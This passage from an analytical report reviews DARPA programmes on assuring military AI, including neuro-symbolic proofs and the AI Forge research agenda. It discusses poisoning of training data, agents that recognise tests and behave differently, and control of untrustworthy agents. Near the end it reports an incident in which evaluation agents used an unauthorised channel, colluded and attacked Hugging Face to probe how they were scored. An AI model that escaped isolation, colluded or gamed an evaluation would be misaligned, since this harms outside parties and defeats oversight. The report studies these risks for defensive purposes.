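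Most people outside the Pentagon will probably never learn those details about SABER. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. These restrictions are reasonable, since a full account of how to defeat a vehicle would help an enemy do it. The agency plans to pass the methods to the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command, among others, so military testers could benefit even if the public sees nothing.

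Secrecy still hinders scientific research. SABER is meant to find out how well attacks that succeed in the laboratory work in the field, and academic researchers need to know this to decide which attacks to defend against. DARPA might be able to publish an overall figure, such as the average loss of effectiveness between laboratory and field, without revealing the vehicle or the method. Otherwise, researchers without a security clearance will have to keep relying on simulators and their own small field tests.

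## Building systems from learned and logical parts: the ANSR and CLARA programmes

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) and Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) programmes fund researchers to build AI from parts that are easier to check, whereas SABER's red team attacks vehicles that are already built. Both programmes combine neural networks with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions from explicit logical rules and can show a proof of each conclusion. Researchers call the combination neuro-symbolic because the rules work on symbols such as "truck" rather than on pixels.

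### Why rules combine and network outputs do not

Suppose the convoy drone's planner has two rules:

1. If a vehicle is the chosen truck and is outside the no-fly zone, the drone may follow it.
2. If the drone may follow a vehicle and has enough battery to return, it flies towards that vehicle.

A pilot or a lawyer can read these rules and compare them with the drone's orders. Software can then combine the rules. Given that vehicle 7 is the chosen truck, that it is outside the zone and that the battery is sufficient, the software concludes that the drone flies towards vehicle 7, and it lists the facts and rules it used. If those facts and rules are correct, so is the conclusion, however long the proof is. Different companies could write the two rules, provided they agree on what "may follow" means.

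A detector outputs something like "truck, 0.93", with no chain of facts and rules that an engineer could check. The detector might be right 93 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and a planner that receives only the score cannot determine which rate applies. Errors can also build up across a series of learned stages, while steps of deduction add none of their own.

Rules also have serious weaknesses, which DARPA described in its call for ANSR proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). They handle uncertainty and raw sensor data poorly, and they often don't cover unexpected events. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, has tens of millions of rules and is still inadequate for many real tasks. Rules can also conflict, and if they allow exceptions, a new rule can overturn a conclusion that engineers had already proved.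 The drone's planner also cannot use its rules until a neural network has turned the video into the statement "vehicle 7 is the chosen truck".

### ANSR's city drone

ANSR grew out of the limits of Assured Autonomy. Researchers had become better at finding a network's faults, but their only repair was retraining, which may not remove the fault, according to DARPA's *ANSR*. A monitor can keep a vehicle safe, but the mission fails if the monitor keeps switching to the backup. DARPA hypothesized that networks fail partly because developers cannot give them background knowledge. DARPA cited an earlier experiment in which symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of object locations and raised accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline in several cases.

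In the programme's test mission, a drone surveys a crowded city on its own. A soldier marks the area of interest, and the drone must work out who and what is there, separate adversaries from civilians, and choose where to look next. It also carries a payload for effects (a military term that covers weapons and jamming), which it uses under a person's supervision. DARPA asked for a tenfold improvement over existing methods, and for performance to fall by less than 5 percent when testers change the kinds of people and vehicles in a scene or the way they move.

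In the first phase, DARPA divided the mission into separate experiments. In one, the software chose where to fly, using perfect information about its surroundings. In another, it interpreted the scene while a person guided the aircraft. The teams would connect perception to flight decisions only in the second phase, so success in the first would be weak evidence that the complete drone would work. The third phase is to end with live exercises. If the 48-month programme began in January 2023, as DARPA told bidders to assume, it will end in January 2027.

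DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations that develop the algorithms. Four of them (SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace) also develop methods for assuring those algorithms. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory evaluates everyone's work and acts as the red team. One award of $6.4 million over four years went to a partnership of SRI, Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the military academy at West Point (West Point's *ACI team receives $1 million of $6.4 million DARPA award*). The partnership's system, TrinityNS, combines large pretrained models with logic programming (SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*).

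### What one ANSR team measured

For the first phase, the research company STR and Microsoft built a simulator that generates cities, weather and missions (*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, 2024). A team at Monash University in Australia used it to test a search drone (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, *NEUSIS*, 2024). The drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square while staying out of forbidden zones. A car counted as found if the drone reported its position to within 5 metres.

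The drone, also called NEUSIS, has three main parts. Neural networks find vehicles and classify their type and colour. A "world model" combines these sightings over time and applies simple physical rules, such as discarding a car that appears to be inside a wall or high above the ground. A planner decides which area to search first and finds a path around the forbidden zones. It receives these zones as map coordinates, so it does not have to recognise them in a picture.

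Cai and colleagues replaced the parts of a baseline system one at a time:

| Planner | Vehicle recognition | World model | Cars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% |
| New | Baseline | No | 31.7% |
| Baseline | New | No | 36.2% |
| Baseline | New | Yes | 36.3% |
| New | New | No | 40.3% |
| New | New | Yes | 61.8% |

The world model added almost nothing with the old planner and more than 21 percentage points with the new one. This is probably because the new planner uses the world model's estimates to decide where to search next, whereas the old one is designed to cover an area systematically. The table is direct evidence that a component's contribution depends on the system around it, so testing the world model with only one of the planners would have given a very misleading estimate of its value.

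The complete drone still missed 38 percent of the cars, and about three in ten of the reports it made in flight were wrong. It also started with a correct map of every wall, tree and road, which a drone over a foreign city might not have. One part of its reasoning is hard to check in advance because a language model writes the short programs that specify what the vision networks should look for. NEUSIS shows that rules and maps can make a learned system more effective, but Cai and colleagues measured its performance and did not prove its answers correct.

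### CLARA's complaint about added-on reasoning

Proof is central to CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026. Its manager, Benjamin Grosof of the Defense Sciences Office, told bidders it aimed for high assurance for AI "systems of systems" that combine many learned and logical parts (Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). His examples include supply chains, war games and the "kill web", the network of sensors, decision software and weapons the military uses to find and attack targets.

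According to DARPA's *CLARA*, industry's main approach is to "tack" reasoning tools onto a large language model. For example, a language model asked to plan a supply route might write a query for a logic program and turn the reply into prose. The logic program can prove its reply correct, but the proof doesn't cover how the language model decided whether to ask, translated the question into logic or reported the result.

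CLARA's teams are to build reasoning into the "guts" of the model, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The model would use logic both when it learns and when it answers. Teams may still use language models, as one kind of neural network.

The complaint is fair for a tool that the language model can misuse or ignore, but safeguards outside a model can be effective. The F-16's ground-collision system works from outside because it can take control of the aircraft, and a proof about such a monitor still holds after the network is retrained. Grosof wants rules such as "don't target if too close to school bus" built into models instead, which gives up some of the separation between the safeguard and the network. In either place, the rule works only if another part of the system detects the bus.

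### What the CLARA teams must deliver

CLARA has two technical areas. In the first, several teams each develop a way to combine learning and reasoning, along with its theory, algorithms and open-source software. In the second, a team builds a library that lets all these tools work together, with common data formats and explanations that cover the whole combined system. No organisation can win awards in both areas. A separate group checks the results and sets problems for two hackathons, in which each team can use any team's tools.

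The work has two phases, of 15 and 9 months, and each award is worth at most $2 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Grosof gave these targets for the teams that develop the methods:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of answers | Fully verifiable | Fully verifiable |
| Error rate | No higher than the state of the art | No higher than the state of the art |
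| Kinds of component closely combined | At least 2, one of them learned and one logical | At least 3, two of them learned and one logical |
| Computing time | Polynomial in use | Polynomial in use and in training |
| Reliability on the combined task | Better than the state of the art | Better than the state of the art |
| Training data for a new task | Not measured | Less than the state of the art |

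"Fully verifiable" means that software can check a proof of each output. The explanation must also be readable in layers, so that a user can open any step and see no more than about ten others beneath it. Grosof's model for this is a 2015 pilot project that checked whether banks complied with a Federal Reserve rule. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. However, a bank already has much of the relevant information in its records, whereas a drone has to infer it from pictures.

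The error target is less demanding than it looks, because teams choose their own problems and propose the existing system they want to match. In 2022 DARPA expected the best available software to recognise only 60 percent of objects in video with a moderate amount of training data. A system that matched this would still fail to recognise four objects in ten, even if it proved every conclusion it reached.

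The third target counts kinds of component, so one neural network joined to one logic program would meet the first-phase target. That is a reasonable start for exploratory research, but such a system is much simpler than a kill web.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. With 600 inputs, a method that takes 600³ steps needs about a fifth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. One that takes 600⁶ steps is also polynomial, but needs about a year and a half. The target therefore excludes the methods that slow down most sharply as problems grow, but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are fast enough for a drone. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) found in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly* that the reasoning step already slows such systems because it runs on ordinary processors,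 and they developed a version for graphics chips.

### Teaching a network through an addition rule

Grosof used DeepProbLog, software from KU Leuven in Belgium, to show that learned and logical AI can work as one system. DeepProbLog can train a network to read handwritten digits from pairs of pictures, with each pair labelled only with the sum of its two digits.

The network gives each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. Let pᵢ be the probability that the left picture shows the digit i, and qⱼ the probability that the right one shows j. A logical rule defines addition, and the software uses it to find every pair of digits that would produce the total s:

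P(total = s) = Σ pᵢ qₛ₋ᵢ

The sum runs over all values of i for which both i and s − i are digits. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct total more probable.

Suppose a pair of pictures shows a 3 and a 5, labelled with their total, 8. The network thinks the left picture is a 3 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. It thinks the right one is a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 0 with probability 0.3. Two readings give the correct total. The reading 3 + 5 has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and 8 + 0 has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Together they have a probability of 0.54, of which 3 + 5 accounts for 78 percent. The training step therefore raises the network's confidence in both the 3 and the 5 towards 0.78. If the same 3 later appears beside a clear 1 with a total of 4, it can't be read as an 8.

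This is what DARPA means by reasoning in the guts of a model. The rule affects what the network learns, rather than only checking the finished network's answers. It also means fewer labels are needed, since one total provides information about two pictures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that DARPA acknowledges significant limitations in existing systems of this kind. Addition is also an easy rule to write, and there are only ten digits to recognise.

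### Six hundred statements

A network's outputs are uncertain, so the reasoning software has to work with probabilities, which can become impossible to compute. Each yes-or-no statement about a scene doubles the number of possible combinations, so two statements, such as "this is a truck" and "it is moving", have four. Grosof's example has 600 statements, and a complete table of their probabilities would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰), more than any computer could store.

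The table shrinks if the statements fall into independent groups. Suppose there are 60 vehicles with ten statements about each, and nothing about one vehicle is evidence about another. Each vehicle needs a table of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries, so the 60 tables have 61,440 entries in total. The software finds the probability of any combination by multiplying one entry from each table.

The saving depends on keeping the groups small. Thirty groups of 20 statements would need about 31 million entries, which is still manageable, but ten groups of 60 would need more than 10¹⁹.

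The independence assumption is often false. Vehicles in a convoy usually have the same owner and turn at the same junctions, so learning that the first truck is military should change the probabilities for the rest. Sensors can also fail together, as the drone's two cameras do in fog. A program that assumed independence could produce the wrong probability even if every step of its proof was valid.

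Grosof's slide refers to conditional independence, which is a weaker and more realistic assumption. The groups can all depend on a shared condition, such as fog, as long as they are independent of one another both in fog and in clear weather. This requires a separate set of tables for each case, or about 123,000 entries in total. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would need about 63 million. The method can therefore handle a few known common causes, but too many would cancel the reduction in table size, and the calculation is still wrong if an important common cause has been overlooked.

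A prospective bidder raised this problem with DARPA, noting that the structure is often unknown in practice and may change with the data. DARPA replied that it expected learning the structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges. It disagreed that the structure must be known in advance, or that learning it would necessarily make the computation impossible again. DARPA gave no example, and answering the question is part of the work the teams would be funded to do.

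### What a proof leaves out

A system can prove that its conclusion follows from its inputs even when the network that supplied those inputs has misread the scene. Suppose a network is trained with DeepProbLog's addition rule, and every training pair contains one 3 and one 5. If the network reads every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3, every total still comes out right, and the software can prove each total from those readings. The fault appears only when the system is given a different pair, such as two 3s, and answers 10. More varied training pairs would prevent this particular mistake, but nobody can list in advance every combination that might occur on a battlefield.

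The wording of a rule can make a perception error more or less dangerous. If the network misses a school bus, the rule "do not attack with proof that a school bus is near" permits the attack. The rule "attack only with proof that no school bus is near" is safer, but only if that proof requires more than a failure to detect a bus. Logic programs commonly treat whatever they cannot prove as false, so a missed bus could count as proof that no bus is near.

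One of Grosof's methods for saving computing time raises the same issue. It lets the software label a statement "undefined" instead of working out whether it is true. If the presence of a bus is undefined, the first rule blocks the attack and the second permits it.

DARPA wants to handle the uncertainty by having the system report how reliable its probabilities are. A bidder had objected that proofs about probabilities mean little unless the network's probabilities are accurate. The bidder asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may fall within a target area. DARPA replied that inferences should come with information about the probabilities, such as upper and lower limits. It did not say what probability would justify an attack, which is a legal and moral question that reasoning software cannot settle.

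Limits on how likely each fact is do help when facts are wrongly treated as independent, because the worst-case arithmetic for the drone's chain of stages also works for a chain of facts, even if they depend on one another. But to guarantee that a conclusion resting on ten facts is at least 95 percent likely, each fact would have to be at least 99.5 percent likely. Someone still has to justify those limits by testing the network, and they may no longer hold when the weather or the enemy changes. Specifying what a camera should recognise was also the hardest problem for the taxiing aircraft, and CLARA leaves it largely to the teams. DARPA wrote that the methods "could" address how a network's outputs get their meaning as logical symbols.

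A better argument for the programme is that proofs make mistakes easier to trace and fix. A proof lists every reading a conclusion relied on. If the drone follows the wrong truck, an investigator can see whether the detector misidentified the vehicle or a rule was wrong, and an engineer can correct a single rule without retraining everything. Such a record would have helped the Navy's investigators after the drone-boat collisions. CLARA's teams must also show by testing that the combined system makes more correct decisions than a conventional one, including in unusual cases.

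CLARA pays less attention to two parts of the wider system: its users and its hardware. *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*, from Intelligence Community News, reports that the programme's definition of assurance requires "strong explainability to humans". But DARPA told bidders that it did not expect the development teams to plan for experiments that need ethical approval for research on people. Only the independent evaluators might need that approval. XAI's results showed that a clear explanation does not always improve a user's decisions. CLARA also concentrates on software, so delays in a radio link or faults in a sensor are mostly outside its scope.

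Its approach may also be hard to apply to equipment the Pentagon already buys, because putting logic inside a contractor's finished detector or planner requires access that the buyer may not have. DARPA is willing to fund ways of combining existing models, but it expects teams mainly to build their own and strongly prefers open data and software.

### Awards and first results

DARPA planned to make the CLARA awards by 16 June 2026 and start work on 22 June. By October it did not appear to have announced the winners or any results. If the work started on time, the first phase will last until September 2027 and the second until June 2028, so even a programme that was going well would have little to publish yet.

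The Pentagon is also funding related mathematics outside DARPA. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million university project, led from Rutgers, on combining learning with rules. Part of the project concerns AI systems that must share changing knowledge over limited radio bandwidth, a problem that CLARA's targets do not cover.

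## AI Forge: the 2026 research agenda shared with universities and AI companies

CLARA's teams will mostly build their own systems from learned and logical parts. AI Forge, which DARPA announced in June 2026, concerns the large general-purpose models that companies have already built, and the agents based on them. These agents are models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and storing notes for later. Universities will do the research, on problems the companies helped choose.

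### From the Action Plan to a shared agenda

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and adversarial robustness. In January 2026 a workshop brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to *AI Forge*, the agenda DARPA published on 1 June, the participants reached consensus on the problems. The agenda sets out fifteen challenges, five on each of the Action Plan's three subjects, and DARPA promised to revise it every six months.

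DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is more convincing for keeping information at different levels of secrecy apart, which few commercial customers need an agent to do, than for preventing attackers from hijacking agents, which any company that sells them has reason to care about. DARPA hopes the research will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest in it themselves.

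DARPA developed the programme jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main contact with companies for testing commercial AI. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testing these versions shows what a model can do without full safeguards, but not how well the safeguards work in the finished product. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same role.

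### Funding, computing power and the first round

Each project lasts up to a year. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduces a letter in which the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website. Computing costs are separate and have no fixed ceiling. Teams estimate how much cloud computing and how many credits for companies' models they need.

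A Pentagon release lists AI Forge at $40 million but does not give the period this covers (*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). The full amount would fund 26 projects at the first round's funding limit.

The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the programme. A governing council chooses the teams, first from five-page summaries and then from presentations at a "Pitch Day". Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information. DARPA cites this on its *AI Forge* web page as proof of urgent national demand, but answering takes little effort, and most universities will express interest in new research money.

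By late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first round as closed. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since.

The entry rules may make research on whole systems harder. A university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. Federal agencies outside academia cannot take part, even as subcontractors, nor can national laboratories or the research centres that the government sponsors at universities. This excludes the service laboratories, which have vehicles and test ranges, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that evaluates ANSR. The armed services are among the programme's sponsors and could still help, but a team that wants to test an agent inside real equipment will have to arrange access to it.

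The rules also require fundamental research and favour open-source licences, so outsiders should learn much more from AI Forge than from SABER. But this openness also means researchers will probably have to work with public stand-ins for military systems.

### What the fifteen challenges study

DARPA groups the challenges by purpose. Grouping them by what they mainly study shows how far the agenda goes beyond the single model:

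| Main object of study | Challenges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Finding the causes of its behaviour; automating explanations; steerability; resisting corrupted training data; securing a model that keeps learning | 5 |
| One agent, with its tools and other parts | Tracing failures that develop over many steps; explaining an agent's actions; provenance; containment; control during operation; defence against attackers who adapt | 6 |
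| Several agents | Defending multi-agent systems | 1 |
| The evaluation process | Judging AI-generated science; predicting performance on missions; measuring resistance to attack | 3 |

This grouping is an interpretation, not DARPA's own, and some challenges could fit in a different group. Provenance, for example, covers a whole supply chain, which may include many agents. But on any reasonable count, most of the challenges concern more than one trained model, which was not true of AIQ's three levels of capability.

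The wider system in these challenges is mostly software. DARPA lists secure integration with older equipment among the needs that set military AI apart, yet none of the fifteen challenges is mainly about it. A team could use AI Forge money to study an agent that plans the convoy drone's route, but no challenge specifically covers how that agent would work with the drone's camera, tracker and flight controls.

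The single-model challenges still matter for the drone. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that nobody has tampered with training data gathered from the whole internet, and warns that a small, fixed number of altered files can plant a hidden weakness. Suppose an attacker hides 200 such files among a billion. Inspectors who check a million files at random have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of them, and would then have to recognise it. The challenge therefore asks researchers to limit the harm from corrupted data, even when nobody can find that data.

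DARPA also states that the operational benefits of letting models keep learning in service outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make that learning secure. The military may need models that adapt quickly if an enemy changes tactics every week. But each update would weaken the evidence from earlier test flights.

### Reliability inside the model or around it

In its section on adversarial robustness, DARPA says it wants to move beyond "static, model-centric defenses" and protect everything from the model to the mission. In its challenge on steerability, by contrast, it argues that external wrappers and "brittle system-level guardrails" are not enough, and asks for reliability built into the base model, the general model that developers turn into finished products.

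DARPA has two kinds of failure in mind. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people want. If developers reward the drone only for keeping the truck in view, it may learn to fly dangerously close. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a behaviour that works in training but fails elsewhere. If the chosen truck always led the convoy in training, the drone may have learned to follow whichever vehicle is in front. A wrapper that checks height and position would not detect that the drone was following the wrong vehicle.

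The aim is a model that detects the limits of its competence and refers decisions to a person when the stakes are high. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and refers the 100 in which it has the least confidence to an operator. If those 100 include 40 of the mistakes, the other 900 contain only 10, an error rate of 1.1 percent. In unfamiliar surroundings, though, the model's confidence may no longer be related to its accuracy. The 100 referrals would then include about 5 mistakes, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 5 percent. The operator would receive as many referrals as before, so might not notice the difference.

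Two other control challenges concern agents that may not be trustworthy. One is to keep an agent's actions, permissions and access to information within enforceable limits. The other is to correct or pause an agent during operation without disrupting the mission.

These aims are compatible with steerability, and a careful designer would want both built-in caution and external limits. But developers have to retest built-in caution for each new version of a model, whereas a proof about an external limit can remain valid when the model changes. Building caution into the base model also depends on the company that owns it, so if a university publishes a better training method, the Pentagon benefits only if its suppliers use it.

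### Recording where the parts came from

Testers need to know what has changed in a system before they can decide whether old evidence still applies. In its challenge on provenance, DARPA asks for a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment. The record should show exactly what is running, which parts people wrote and which AI wrote, what has changed since the last version, and how the change affects the risk.

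Assuring a system is hard even when people make all the parts. A system may depend on one company's base model, another's tools and a third's data, all updated on different schedules. Eight parts with three versions each can be combined in 6,561 ways, and testers may have examined only a few. AI agents make this harder when they write code, generate training data or adjust other models, because the people responsible may not know why a part was built the way it was.

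Suppose the supplier of the drone's detector trains a new version on AI-generated pictures of trucks in snow. The generator gives every truck a faint bright outline, and the detector learns to rely on that outline. Over real snow, the detector's boxes get worse and the tracker loses the truck. The tracker's developers see the failure first and may spend weeks looking for a fault in their own code. With a good record, they could see that the detector changed just before the failures started and that its new training pictures were AI-generated.

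DARPA suggests several techniques for making such a record trustworthy. A developer can sign a file with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A secure registry stores the approved versions. If the training process is reproducible, another team can repeat it and check that it produces the model the supplier delivered. None of these techniques shows that the model works well, since a developer can also sign a detector that performs badly.

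Another suggestion is "diff testing", in which testers give two versions the same inputs and look for differences in behavior. Suppose the old and new detectors each find the truck in 9,500 of 10,000 photographs. Their scores are identical, but the new detector may have corrected 300 of the old one's mistakes and made 300 new ones. If most of the new mistakes occur at dusk, the drone will perform worse for a commander who flies it at dusk.

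Testers would have to run both detectors inside the assembled drone to learn how the change affects the risk. A provenance record can still save them work by showing which tests to repeat.

### Defending a group of agents

Only one of DARPA's challenges deals with groups of agents, and it concerns an adversary taking over some of them. A captured agent might give false information to the others, or the adversary might coordinate several captured agents. DARPA wants ways for agents to cooperate even when some are untrustworthy, incentives that resist manipulation, and defences that detect and isolate a captured agent while the rest continue the mission.

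A classic problem in computer science shows why the number of drones matters. Suppose three drones must agree on which way the truck turned, and one may be sending false reports. Drone A reports "left" to B and "right" to C. B then tells C that A reported "left". C cannot tell whether A sent them different reports or B is misreporting what A sent.

A fourth drone solves the problem. If A is the liar, B, C and D exchange what they heard, end up with the same three reports and follow the majority. If B is the liar, C and D have each other's honest reports and outvote it. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars, so ten drones can withstand three. Signed messages relax this requirement, because C could then prove what A had reported.

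The rule protects a group only while most members are sound. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of succeeding against each of ten agents. If the successes are independent, the chance that more than three agents are compromised is about 1.3 percent. But if all ten run the same model, an attack that works on one may work on all, and the chance could be close to 10 percent. Agents can also agree and still be wrong, as when ten uncompromised drones with the same detector all identify the wrong truck.

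DARPA's stated goal is a group of agents whose architecture makes it impossible for an adversary to manipulate the group into causing a catastrophe. The programmes described so far have shown nothing close to this for agents built on large language models. The challenge's focus on adversaries is also narrower than its title suggests, because a group can cause harm without one.

This happened in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cyber-security evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which published its own *OpenAI-Hugging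 Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), had concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this collaboration. The incident depended on the number of agents, a channel between them that was not supposed to exist, and a scoring system they had reason to investigate. A defence that identifies a bad agent by comparing it with the majority would also have failed, because the 700 were the majority.

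### Tests that predict performance on a mission

The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation, where developers expect to find dangerous behaviour before it can do harm. In its challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA identifies a less obvious weakness of such tests, arguing that results from today's fixed sets of questions and tasks do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in use. While AIQ tries to predict a model's score on other questions, this challenge is about whether test results can reliably indicate anything about performance on a mission.

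DARPA gives two reasons why it often does not. Fixed tests leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and a capable agent may learn to recognise a test and behave differently. The second problem undermines the statistics used throughout this field. If the convoy drone's software could tell a test flight from a mission, 300 test flights without a failure, or even 3,000 more, would be evidence only about its behaviour in tests.

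DARPA wants evaluations in which an agent's actions affect what happens next, and in which testers disturb its surroundings while it works and change the tests often enough that developers cannot train for them. Red teams would look for deception and for goals that drift during a long task. DARPA also asks for estimates of the risk of rare disasters, which average scores don't show.

Interventions can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to study rare failures. Suppose the drone loses satellite navigation on one mission in 1,000 and crashes in a fifth of those cases, or once in 5,000 missions. Testers flying ordinary missions would wait a long time to see a crash. If they instead switch off satellite navigation on 50 flights over a safe range and the drone crashes on 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its crash rate without navigation is about 10 to 34 percent. Multiplying by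 the one-in-1,000 chance of losing navigation gives an overall crash rate of between about one in 10,000 missions and one in 3,000.

The calculation depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which must come from another source, such as maintenance records, and an enemy with a jammer could make that figure wrong overnight. It also covers only the disruption that the testers thought of. An unexpected combination, such as losing navigation while the truck passes under a bridge, might be much more dangerous than either event alone.

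To find out whether an evaluation predicts performance in service, researchers would also have to record its predictions, track the same agents once deployed, and compare the predictions with the results. A university team with a twelve-month project and no access to military operations can do this in a realistic simulator, but that would show only that results in one artificial setting predict results in another. The military services would have to supply the data from real operations.

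DARPA describes the results as one part of an assurance case that also includes interpretability, monitoring and containment. Under the first-round rules, separate teams would probably study these subjects, each for its own challenge. Someone will still have to show that the parts work together, for example that the monitor detects the failures found during evaluation.

### A second edition

The second edition of DARPA's agenda has nine challenges instead of fifteen, according to GovSignals. It keeps the three original subjects and adds a fourth, AI assurance, which includes verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise and a challenge called "Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time". That challenge concerns whether people can justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. It is close to the "continual assurance" that Neema proposed for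 vehicles in 2017, but applied to agents.

The title of the steerability challenge has also changed, from the steerability "of AI Models" in the first edition to steerability as objectives and conditions change. It now appears under a heading about keeping authority over agents. Another new challenge concerns control of AI that carries out research and experiments by itself. None of the nine titles mentions provenance or groups of agents, although broader challenges, such as the one on enforcing authorised bounds, could include both.

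GovSignals gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule. If the new projects also last twelve months, each could follow a system through only a few updates, which would be a short trial for a method meant to keep an assurance case valid for years.

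## Why research has concentrated on models, and how far that is true

AI Forge is the newest of the programmes meant to make military AI trustworthy. The programmes differ widely in what researchers tested and in what happened to the results. End dates after 2026 are planned dates.

| Programme | Years | Object of the tests | Kind of evidence | Public result | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
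| XAI | 2017–2021 | One model and its user | User studies | Explanations helped on some tasks | AI Forge continues the research |
| Assured Autonomy | 2018–2022 | Vehicle with learned parts | Proofs, simulation, field trials | Aircraft avoided an obstacle and stopped when its camera was obscured | Public tools |
| GARD | 2019–2024 | One model, later with several sensors | Attacks on public and simulated images | Test tools, but no scores against the targets | Pentagon's AI office has some of the tools |
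| ACE | Trials and flights, 2020–2024 | Jet with a learned pilot | Flights with safety pilots | Dogfights against a crewed F-16 | Led to AIR |
| AIR | Until 2028 | Jets, first singly and then in groups | Flights with safety pilots | First autonomous flight in 2026 | Planned for uncrewed jets |
| Auto GCAS | In service since 2014 | Complete aircraft | Service record | At least 11 aircraft saved | F-16 and F-35 |
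| Navy drone boats | Since 2025 | Boats with autonomy software | Sea trials and patrols | Two accidents, then 450 hours of patrols | In service |
| ANSR | 2023–2027 | Drone with learned and logical parts | Simulation, then live exercises | One team's drone found 62 percent of the cars | None yet |
| AIQ | 2025–2028 | One model | Theorems and experiments | No accuracy figures yet | None yet |
| SABER | 2026–2028 | Complete vehicle | Red-team attacks in the field | None yet | Planned for military testers |
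| CLARA | 2026–2028 | Combined learned and logical parts | Proofs and tests | None yet | None yet |
| AI Forge | Since 2026 | Models, agents and groups of agents | Depends on the project | None yet | None yet |

Researchers in XAI, GARD and AIQ worked mainly on one model at a time. Most of the other programmes test a vehicle or a combination of components, so DARPA has not ignored whole systems. Slides from DARPA (2018) already listed Explainable AI alongside Assured Autonomy and "assurance for machine learning-enabled systems". The agency has worked on conventional software for longer. DARPA's (2024) slides for bidders list eight programmes on making software more secure, including HACMS, which produced the attack-resistant helicopter.

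The main difference is that work on assuring systems is less mature than work on assuring models. Outsiders can check a result from Armory by downloading the software and repeating the attack, but they cannot repeat ACE's dogfights. Auto GCAS has the strongest record of any complete system, but it follows fixed rules and guards against a single hazard. The public evidence on vehicles that depend on learned components consists mostly of simulations, short demonstrations and accident reports.

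Adoption has also been uneven. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's AI office took over some of GARD's tools, but DARPA does not name any vehicle in service that depends on the tools from Assured Autonomy. Deployment does not prove that the evidence for a system was strong. The Navy sent its drone boats on patrol within a year of two accidents whose causes it has not publicly explained.

The best evidence that model testing is ahead of system testing comes from the National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing in 2023. Companies that build test tools for the Pentagon briefed the committee. One had worked on Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone video. The company had cut the time needed to evaluate a supplier's model from months to hours by running the model on images the supplier had not seen. But the tools still measured a model's accuracy "in isolation",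 mostly for computer vision, and did not fully address what happens when the model becomes part of a larger system.

The committee reached the same conclusion about the Air Force's work. Its findings are three years old and cover one service, but SABER's manager and a group from the Army laboratories and the National Security Agency made similar complaints about research on attacks.

### Budgets

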